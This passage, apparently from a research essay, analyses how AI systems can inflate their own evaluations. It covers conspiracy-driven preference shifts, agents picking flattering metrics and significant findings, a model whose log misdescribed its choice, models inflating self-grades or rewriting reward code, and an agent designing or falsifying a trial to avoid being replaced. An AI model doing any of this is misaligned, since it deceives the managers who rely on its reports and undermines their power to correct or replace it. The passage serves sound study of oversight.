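Approval also assumes that the approvers' standards stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose evaluations change, partly because of what an AI system does to them. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them has a positive total after three exposures.

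Judging by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the same principle would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and they list earlier work by Everitt and colleagues among the approaches that resemble judging by initial preferences. An agent that judges by the current rule follows a new rule once the user installs it, which limits the damage, but a user whose views the system has already shaped may never ask for one.

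Managers can change in a similar way. After a year of looking at a dashboard that shows 81%, they may come to regard silence as success. The redesign then worked by their new standard but improved nothing by their old one. We can't always trust the old standard, though, since Wayfair's managers also changed their minds about what a lost sale was, and they had paid orders to justify it. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. So we may not be able to tell from the formal structure alone whether people have learned something or been misled.

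Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences count. All of them either permit influence that people may not want or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One cautious method considers only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every possible set of preferences. Among these, it looks for a policy that cannot be improved on under one set of preferences without a loss under another.

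This test does fairly well on the two KPIs. Inaction scores 620 by the button and 810 by the 48-hour rule. Hiding the link to human staff scores 620 and 850, so it passes the comparison with inaction. Better answers score 660 and 850, which is higher than hiding the link by the button and equal by the 48-hour rule. The test therefore leads to better answers if the agent can provide them. If it can't, hiding the link remains acceptable by both metrics, because neither includes the harm to customers who wanted to reach a person.

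The same difficulty appears in Koch's account of self-modification, which has four levels. The support example could illustrate them as follows:

| Level | What changes | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the system's organization | The agent answers tickets |
| Local | Low-level rules, such as a model's weights | It adjusts how it answers refund questions |
| Structural | Control rules or ways of learning | It changes how it learns from past tickets |
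| Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | It revises the KPI that decides which changes to keep |

A change to the criterion for evaluating outcomes must itself be judged by some criterion. If that is the old criterion, the change is only as sound as the old criterion. If it is a different one, somebody has to state it and explain why it should have authority. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. Judging plans by the current rule means using the old criterion, while human approval relies on the managers' judgment, which the agent may have influenced.

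Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own evaluation criterion, because designers usually set that criterion from outside. The support agent does not qualify either, since managers make the final change. On Koch's account, counting the managers as part of the system would not show that the agent alone can revise its criterion.

An error in the top criterion can spread quickly to everything below it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, keep the one an evaluator rates best, and continue learning from there. Each agent's behaviour is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent converges on that target, and generating more variants only speeds this up. The population can still recover, because agents with the right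 behaviour do better in the real environment and eventually outnumber the rest.

That recovery is slow when the error is small. Suppose the best probability is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, with the learning settings that Lo and Zhao use in their illustration. At the long-run rates in their theorem, the agent eliminates 99% of its shortfall, as measured by the evaluator's standard, in about six generations. Real outcomes take about 450 generations to reduce the population's true shortfall by 99%. A company in this position would see its KPI improve long before it learned of the mistake by losing customers.

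### Does a trained model seek reward at all?

Most of these results concern agents that maximize reward. But training only strengthens rewarded behaviour, so a model rewarded for solving tickets may develop habits or aims that concern tickets rather than its score.

*The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* (Halberstadt, 2021) illustrates the claim in its title with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. In principle, a superhuman version could perfect its predictions by hacking the internet so that every article had identical text. Halberstadt thinks this unlikely because hacking would improve predictions only once the model did it very well, so training would not reinforce early attempts. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet many people use birth control.

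Africa and Ting's lemma identifies the best policy, but it does not by itself predict what training will produce, because training finds that policy only if the model tries manipulation and receives a reward for it. This objection is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts with no knowledge. Language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their reasoning about the grader from the start.

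*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests models by training them on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. The researchers applied this method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and the tendency generally grew during the run. The results count against a confident claim that trained models ignore reward. However, siding with a grader is different from changing one, and the models tested were not finished products.

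A separate reply does not assume that the model cares about reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that patterns of thought gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads to their own selection. A model that seeks reward fits this description, and so does one with a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well.

Suppose a company runs two versions of its support agent in two departments. One tends to propose KPIs that require phone calls to customers, and the other tends to propose KPIs that require no effort from anyone. Neither agent has an internal representation of its own score. Both solve 62% of their tickets, but the second department adopts the 48-hour rule and reports 81%. If the company then copies the version with the higher KPI to every department, it has selected for a tendency to propose metrics that overstate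 performance.

This happens only if the company uses the new metric to choose between versions. If it compared them by the button, they would tie. Likewise, the selection model implies that altering a reward in a log file helps a pattern survive only if it also changes the reward used in training.

The company's choice between versions acts as an outer loop around each version's training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how such a loop can reveal an incentive that was present but hidden from the learner. So even if a model shows no tendency to alter its metric during ordinary training, repeated selection could still produce that tendency.

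Selection also does not fully explain a model's behaviour, because models keep many tendencies from earlier training and some never try the behaviour that would score best. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motivations. It also notes that similar behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment. If managers banned metrics based on silence, an agent with a narrow habit of proposing them might have no other metric to propose, while an agent that pursued its score could look for another flaw.

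## How choosing among honest metrics can inflate a result

An AI system can make its results look better by influencing which of several valid metrics people use to grade it, even if it falsifies no records and proposes no flawed metrics. It can have this influence before the results are in, when someone designs the test, or afterward, when someone picks the most flattering number.

### Picking a metric after seeing the results

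Suppose a company has 20 ways to estimate the share of problems that its support agent solves, such as phone surveys and expert reviews of sampled conversations. The true share is 62%. Every metric is right on average, but each monthly reading has a random error that is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and independent of the other metrics' errors. If the agent reports the highest reading each month, the reported share will average 67.6%. Anyone who recomputes the chosen metric will get the number the agent reported.

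The excess of 5.6 points is 1.87 standard deviations, which is the expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) the density at x. All n draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest draw, and its mean is

E[max] = ∫ x · n · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(x) dx.

The integral is 1.16 for five metrics, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Most of the gain comes from the first few alternatives, so restricting an agent to a short list of approved metrics helps less than one might expect.

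Real metrics also share some of their errors, since an unusually easy month raises all of them. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error in metric i can be written as √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Eᵢ, where Z is common to all the metrics and Eᵢ is specific to metric i. Choosing among metrics doesn't change Z, so the gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the gain from 20 metrics falls from 1.87 to 1.32 standard deviations, or 4 points in the example. At ρ = 0.9, it is still 1.8 points.

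Averaging all 20 metrics does not inflate the expected score, because the errors average zero. It also reduces the noise from 3 points to about 0.7 if the errors are independent, or to about 2.2 if their correlation is 0.5. The average no longer protects against inflation if someone can drop a few low readings after seeing them.

If the company keeps the winning metric for another month, the errors are new and the expected reading returns to 62%, which will look like a decline. An agent that picks again every month can avoid this apparent decline. Some errors, however, persist from month to month. For example, a phone survey might always rate a polite agent too highly. The same arithmetic applies if the 20 metrics have lasting errors that average zero across the group, but the chosen metric then stays too high on new data.

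### Do AI agents choose this way?

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave AI agents data from simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose among nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at two dates. They could also choose which participants to include and which regression to run. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding".

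By the usual standard, a finding is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. An analysis chosen in advance would therefore find a significant effect in about 5% of these datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Eighteen independent measures would offer at least one significant result in 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%, of datasets, so Luna must also have used the other choices it was free to make. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, which shows that the analyses were sound and the inflation came from choosing among them.

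An agent's account of its search is weak evidence about whether it chose an analysis because of the result. In a second exercise, on immigration and support for welfare, Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", though it had written in its log that trying the others was not a "result-driven decision". Gunsilius and colleagues then reran Luna on many subsets of the data and found that it was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose the same analysis in subsets where the result was strong.

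Other experiments found less of this. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two older AI research systems a pair of equally valid accuracy metrics and corrupted the data so that one metric came out lower. When the shape-weighted metric was listed first, one system, Agent Laboratory, reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. Choosing a metric by its position in a list is arbitrary, but it does not inflate the score on average unless whoever writes the list knows the results.

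The same systems did select by test score when they decided which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The second system, The AI Scientist v2, then picked that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal.

*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that two agents' estimates hardly changed when the agents were explicitly told to look for results supporting a hypothesis. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. The tendency to favor results that support a hypothesis evidently varies with the model and the task, so a company can't assume that its own agent lacks it.

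Fixing the metric before anyone sees the results removes this source of inflation. Gunsilius and colleagues instead correct for the choice afterwards by resetting the agent and replaying it on hundreds of subsets of the data, to estimate how much more often it picks an analysis when the result looks good. In their main simulation, the correction reduced Luna's false findings from 98% to about 5%, but it also missed more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay method detected the increase in 50% of datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

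### Designing the test before the results

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a court case to show that a designer who commits to a test in advance can still tilt the outcome. A prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but must report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict the guilty 30% after a perfect one.

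The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share x of the innocent ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

This is at least 0.5 when x is at most 3/7, so the prosecutor chooses x = 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts, but a slightly smaller x would break the tie and lose the prosecutor very few convictions. No other investigation can produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

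The judge understands all this and does the best she can with the evidence. She decides 70 cases correctly, the same number she would have gotten right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a broader version in which an AI system informs a person who must answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The person wants to answer correctly, while the system's objective is to get as many "yes" answers as possible. If the questions are independent, the system's best strategy leaves the person no more accurate than before. If the questions are related, the person's accuracy can rise, but by at most half of its original level.

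The court example also applies to an AI system that proposes the test used to decide whether to keep it. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a new support agent is good enough, and will keep it if a trial raises that chance to at least 50%. The agent's best proposal is a trial that all good agents and 3/7 of bad agents would pass, perhaps because it includes a large share of routine tickets. This gives the agent a 60% chance of being kept, twice its chance under a perfectly accurate trial. The agent doesn't need to know whether it is good, because the designer in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model starts with the same information as the judge.

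The incentive is different for a system that managers already trust. If they think it is 60% likely to be good, they will keep it by default. A trial can then only hurt its chances of being kept, so the system does best by proposing one that gives them no new information.

Fixing the trial in advance does not remove the agent's advantage, which comes from choosing the design. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model already assumes that the designer is committed to the test, and they give the public registration of medical trials as a real example. Registration stops researchers from choosing an outcome measure after seeing the results, but the sponsor can still register a favourable design.

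### What the managers need to know

The judge's 70 correct decisions depend on her knowing how the investigation works. Suppose managers believe that 3/7 of bad agents pass the trial, when 5/7 actually do. Of every 100 agents, 80 will pass, and the managers will keep them all, although only 30 are good. They then make 50 correct decisions, compared with 70 if they had ignored the trial and rejected every agent.

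Managers know a test's design in this sense only if they know its error rates as well as its formula. The managers who considered the 48-hour rule knew only the formula, so the model's result that a rational judge loses nothing would not have applied to them.

It also matters whether the designer is committed to reporting the result honestly, because an agent might falsify it. *Persuasion via weak institutions* analyses a designer who can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its own, when the reader cannot tell which one has arrived. Suppose the support agent replaces its trial result with a pass 20% of the time, and managers know this. Of 70 bad agents, 14 now pass because of falsification. The agent can compensate with a stricter trial that passes only 2/7 of the other 56, which is 16. In total, 30 bad agents pass again, so the agent stays in use 60% of the time, as before.

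More falsification would backfire. At a 50% falsification rate, even an otherwise perfect trial passes 35 bad agents and 30 good ones. An agent that passes has only a 46% chance of being good, so informed managers would keep none. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a designer who cannot commit never gains more from persuasion than one who can. The agent benefits from falsifying results only if managers underestimate how often it does so. If managers did not know about the 20% falsification rate and the agent kept its original lenient trial, 38 bad agents would pass and managers would be right in 62 cases.

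### Adding a second test

The 60% figure also holds only if managers have no other evidence. After a pass they are exactly undecided, so even a little more information helps. Suppose they apply their own check to the 60 agents that passed, and it is right 80% of the time for good and bad agents alike. They keep 24 good agents and 6 bad ones, and their correct decisions rise from 70 to 88.

An agent that expects the check can adapt its proposal. Its best trial now sorts agents into a weak group, in which 20% are good, and a strong group, in which 80% are. Managers keep every agent in the strong group, but keep those in the weak group only if they pass the check. The agent stays in use 43% of the time instead of 60%, and managers are right in 80 cases. They would be right just as often using only their own check, so the agent's trial again adds nothing to their accuracy.

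A second designer with the opposite interest would do more to limit the inflation. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order any test, and the judge sees every result. Either lawyer can order a perfect test, which leads to 30 convictions per 100 defendants whatever the other orders. Neither can then expect to do better than that, so the prosecutor loses the 30 extra convictions.

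This argument works only if both sides have access to a perfect test. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016) finds that competition tends to reveal more information when every party can choose any test. Their *Competition in Persuasion* (2017) shows that the effect is ambiguous in general and depends on which tests each party can use. For instance, a critic limited to the support agent's own ticket records could not run a perfect test.

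A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also called *Competition in Persuasion*, supports the basic pattern. People who designed a test alone made it noisy, as the theory predicts. When a second designer could add a test, the two together revealed more than the lone designer had.

Competition between suppliers could have a similar effect. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who compete for one customer and each design the test of their own proposal. In the model, each rival discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity.

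A second AI system will not necessarily oppose the first. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user advised by several AI agents, none of which needs to share the user's goals. Its guarantee requires that some weighted average of the agents' goals be close to the user's. If every agent's only goal is to keep AI in use, every weighted average is that same goal, and adding more agents does not help. Two copies of the support agent would probably fail for this reason.

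### Changing the decision rule

Managers who let the agent design its trial can still limit its advantage by committing to a stricter rule. If they keep an agent only when the probability that it is good is at least t, it can stay in use at most 0.3/t of the time. The table shows the agent's best trial under three rules, for 100 agents, 30 of them good.

| Required probability | Good agents kept | Bad agents kept | Correct decisions |
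|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

In the extreme case, Kamenica and Gentzkow note, a judge who commits to acquitting whenever any doubt remains forces the prosecutor to disclose everything. Such a rule is hard to keep, because managers who demand 75% confidence and reach only 60% after a trial would still do better, on that evidence, to keep the agent. If the agent expects them to give in, it will propose the lenient trial.

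Managers can also remove the incentive with a gradual decision rule, which gives the agent a share of tickets equal to the probability that it is good. A trial can move that probability up or down, but its average across possible results must equal the original 30%, so the agent's expected share is 30% whatever trial it proposes. The agent no longer gains from a lenient design, but it also has no reason to propose an informative one, and bad agents would still receive some tickets.

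Managers who only want the right answer would choose a perfect trial if they could run one. The agent may know of useful tests that they would not have thought of, so it makes sense to ask it for proposals. But it is safer for the people who bear the consequences of a wrong decision to choose the final design, and they need an independent estimate of how often a bad agent would pass the trial.

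## Experiments on models that grade themselves or write their own criteria

When a language model is in training, its score feeds directly into the next update, usually with no manager who can turn down a bad metric. Training is therefore a good place to observe what happens when a system influences its own score. In an early demonstration in 2024, Denison and co-authors trained a model on tasks with simple loopholes, and it occasionally went on to rewrite its own reward code. Later experiments separate the parts of the problem by giving a model control of its grade, the verdict on each criterion, or the criteria themselves.

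### When a model's own grade is its reward

Africa and Ting tested their lemma about manipulation on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both are open models and small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained the models for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing simple arithmetic such as adding single digits, and summarizing a news article in one sentence.

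In the control condition, the reward came from an outside check. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from the outside check. The self-grade condition used the same prompts as the honest condition, but the model's grade became its reward. Any difference between these two conditions should therefore come from the incentive, not from self-grading itself.

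When self-grades were the reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 under outside grading. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy.

| Task | Inflation when the grade is the reward | Inflation when the grade has no effect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summarization | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
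| Sentiment | about 0.20 | near zero or negative |

For sentiment, the incentive explains essentially all of the inflation. For summaries, it explains about 0.37, and the other 0.55 was present without the incentive. If summaries in the honest condition also scored about 0.20, their average self-grade was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 when the grade determined the reward. On that assumption, the incentive raised the self-grade by roughly 0.2 and lowered the summaries' actual score by roughly 0.15. Once reward no longer depends on the summary, training stops reinforcing good summaries, whatever happens to the grades.

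The remaining 0.55 is probably not all overconfidence. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so a self-grade of 0.75 might be reasonable on a different scale. The honest condition also did not reward accurate grades. Separating the grade from the reward removes the incentive to inflate the grade, but it does not teach a model to grade itself well.

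In the self-grade condition, Llama mostly abandoned the task, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Someone who checked only whether Mistral could do the arithmetic might have missed the inflated grades.

The models were small, the tasks were simple, and a model could manipulate its reward just by writing a higher number. A more capable model might not manipulate its reward, or might do so more subtly. Africa and Ting also warn that such a model could recognize that its grades affect whether people deploy it, and might then inflate them even if they weren't used in training. Their experiment did not test this.

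### Self-preference under somebody else's rubric

Few organizations would let a model choose its own score. Much more often, a model judges whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric that somebody else wrote. This leaves less room for inflated scores, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some inflation remains.

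The researchers had twelve models from five families answer questions and then judge the answers. Two of the three benchmarks use criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. For each judge, they calculated how often it passed its own answers on criteria those answers had failed, and divided this by the same error rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

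| Judge | Ratio on coding tests | Ratio on medical criteria |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 comes from a small number of mistakes. It was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its mistakes fell disproportionately on its own code. A strong programmer's remaining bugs may be harder for anyone to spot, which could raise the ratio. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest of the four groups.

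Self-preference could come from blind spots as well as favouritism, since a model that overlooked a bug while writing code may well overlook it again while checking. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was greater in judges that were better at recognizing their own output, which suggests that blind spots aren't the only cause. The cause affects the remedy, because disguising who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism but wouldn't help the judge notice a bug it had missed.

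The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of judgement. No program could check the answers, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models as a reference and corrected for each judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5. The other ten judges were within 3 points of the reference, and the Llama models showed no clear preference for their own family. The true bias may be somewhat larger, because the reference panel included a model from every family.

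Self-preference was strongest on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals. It was also stronger on negative criteria, which deduct points when they apply, than on positive ones. It was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

A system that overrates its own work more on some criteria than on others can gain from a metric redesign, even if every criterion is sensible. Suppose it overrates its communication by 10 points but doesn't overrate its accuracy. Raising the weight on communication from 20% to 40% would increase the overstatement in its total score from 2 points to 4. A manager could have good reasons to approve the new weights and would see no change in the system's answers.

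A majority vote of judges from different model families reduced the bias on the instruction-following benchmark but did not eliminate it. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed also helped on that benchmark. In medicine, though, dropping those criteria might remove some of the ones that matter most to patients, such as whether the answer should have directed them to an emergency department.

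The inflation could be worse if the judge also wrote the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a controlled comparison from the benchmark ProfBench. A model that both wrote the criteria and scored the answers inflated its estimates of quality in ways that did not occur with criteria written by people.

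### Winning on the rubric and losing on quality

Training tests a rubric far more heavily than a one-time evaluation does, because the model can learn over thousands of attempts which kinds of answer score well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this training can go wrong: the judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

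They use a weighted score that extends the earlier refund rubric to criteria with negative weights:

R = [Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)] / Σ |w|

Here g is 1 if the judge finds that a criterion is met and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, and the second covers those with negative weights, where an answer earns points by avoiding the fault. Suppose a rubric gives +5 for stating the refund deadline, +3 for linking the form and −2 for a false claim. An accurate answer with the deadline but no link scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer with the deadline, the link and a false claim scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. Training on this rubric would push a model toward the second answer even if the judge never made a mistake.

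Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but never supplied the reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on about 92% of the criteria in both fields.

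Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to its judge, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent improvement was credit it hadn't earned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

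The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges erred in much the same ways. They credited an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, assumed it said something it didn't, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. So a second judge may not catch what the first one misses, even if it is much more accurate overall.

The other problem appeared in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions when it compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

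A likely reason is that it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the model met more of the criteria for including something and slightly fewer of the second kind, while its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem. They also trained only once in each configuration.

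The panel also consists of language models, so its overall preferences aren't a definitive measure of quality. But LLM judges usually favour long answers, which should have helped the trained model. The panel preferred the shorter answers anyway, and this makes the result more convincing.

Comparing whole answers can avoid the problem of a missing criterion. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study of legal work in which rubric scores correlated at only 0.15 with the true ranking of quality, while comparisons between pairs of answers correlated at 0.91. But Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in rubrics. Whole-answer comparison is therefore a better check when the judge is unrelated to the system it is judging.

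### Models that learn to write their own criteria

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful for training as the model improves. The training methods in these studies sample several answers to a question and make the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Once every answer meets every criterion, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. Three systems published in 2026 try to solve this by training a model to write rubrics while it learns to meet them.

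*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to write the rubrics used to grade its answers. The model spends 50 steps learning to answer questions, with its own rubrics determining the reward, and then 50 steps learning to write better rubrics. A smaller, fixed model applies the rubrics. The reward for a new rubric depends mainly on how much higher this judge scores a preferred answer than a worse one.

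EvoLM builds its preference pairs from the model's own output, for example by assuming that a recent answer is better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, so nobody outside the loop decides which answer is preferred. The frozen judge and a check of the rubric's format do stay outside the loop.

RACE, the system described in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses models of the same sizes and also freezes the judge. It revises rubrics when too many groups of answers receive nearly equal, high scores, and it trains the rubric writer on questions where the old rubric gave varied answers similar scores. For each question, it takes the answers that the old rubric scored highest and lowest, and rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between their scores while keeping the same answer ahead.

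Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep more of the system fixed in *EvoRubrics*. An outside model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the answers, and the rubrics doctors wrote for HealthBench serve as a reference. A new rubric earns reward in four equal parts: for spreading out the scores, for covering different aspects of quality, for resembling the reference rubric, and for helping the model revise its answers in ways that the reference rubric rewards.

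The last two parts matter because spread doesn't depend on which answers score higher. A rubric that scores three answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has the same spread as one that scores them 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so something else has to determine which order is right.

### Did the criteria become stricter?

EvoLM provides the best evidence that machine-written criteria can improve. Training reduced the share of the model's criteria that were just labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", from 21.9% to 0.3%, and raised the share that included a specific expected value from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a writing task with a required keyword, the trained model replaced the label with a criterion requiring the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph, which even a small judge model can check.

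More concrete criteria are harder to satisfy by accident, but they aren't necessarily stricter. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria covering the formulas, the method, the result and the explanation. The trained model put 80% of the weight on the correct answer, 144, and only 5% on a logical explanation. An answer that gave the number and little else could therefore score about 0.80, up from about 0.20. This weighting may suit a maths problem, where the answer matters most, but it makes the rubric more lenient about reasoning.

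The expected value, 144, also comes from the model. It is correct here, but if the model had arrived at 124 instead, it could have written that into the rubric and rewarded itself for repeating the mistake. Making a criterion concrete doesn't prevent this kind of error. The support agent's 48-hour rule was also concrete enough for a program to apply perfectly.

RACE's criteria changed in the same direction but by less. The share of mere labels fell from 20.9% early in training to 9.9%, and the share with specific values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. When Chen and colleagues reran EvoLM's method, labels made up 4% of criteria at step 400 but about 12% at step 1,000, where Li and colleagues, who developed the method, report 0.3%. Chen and colleagues count any criterion of up to 40 characters as a label, so the two papers' figures may not be quite comparable, and a rerun never reproduces a training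 process exactly. Still, the rise after step 400 suggests that criteria can become vague again if training continues.

The rubrics in the rerun also became worse at distinguishing answers. The share of groups in which every answer received the same score rose from 27% at step 400 to 44% at step 1,000. With RACE, this share stayed at around a quarter. In 95.5% of RACE's tied groups, every answer passed with a score of at least 0.8. The scores alone don't show whether the answers were good or the criteria were too easy.

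Ding and colleagues give no comparable count for EvoRubrics. They expected the criteria to become more demanding as the model improved, and the reward for spread does discourage rubrics that everything passes.

### What outside tests found

A self-grading training loop can raise its own scores, so the most useful results come from tests not used in training. EvoLM's model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. It averaged 67.5% when trained on rubrics from its untrained version, and 66.7% with rubrics from the larger GPT-4.1. Learning to write rubrics therefore added 1.8 points. RACE averaged 73.0% on eight of those benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM.

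Li and colleagues also tested whether EvoLM's rubrics ranked answers in the same order as expert-written rubrics. On HealthBench, the two rankings agreed on 58.4% of pairs, compared with 53.0% before training and 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Training improved agreement, but guessing would give about 50%, so the rubrics remain a poor substitute for expert ones.

In the EvoLM paper, Li and colleagues compared EvoLM with a conventional reward model, which outputs a single score without criteria. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of picking the better answer, the reward model was right 86.4% of the time, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM. But the model trained on the reward model's scores averaged 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks, almost 10 points below EvoLM. This bears on the idea of "KPIs for KPIs", because a metric can do very well in a test on existing answers and still fail once a system starts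 optimizing for it.

### Can such a loop correct itself?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey that warned of self-confirming loops, gives a reason to doubt that these gains can continue indefinitely. A loop that relies only on its own judgements provides no evidence of errors in them.

RACE's reward shows how such a loop could preserve a mistake. Suppose the old rubric gives a polite but wrong answer 0.9 and a blunt but correct one 0.8. RACE divides a new rubric's gap between the two answers by the old gap of 0.1, then limits the result to between −1 and 1. For this pair, a new rubric that favours the wrong answer by 0.3 earns the maximum reward of 1, while one that favours the correct answer by 0.2 earns the minimum of −1.

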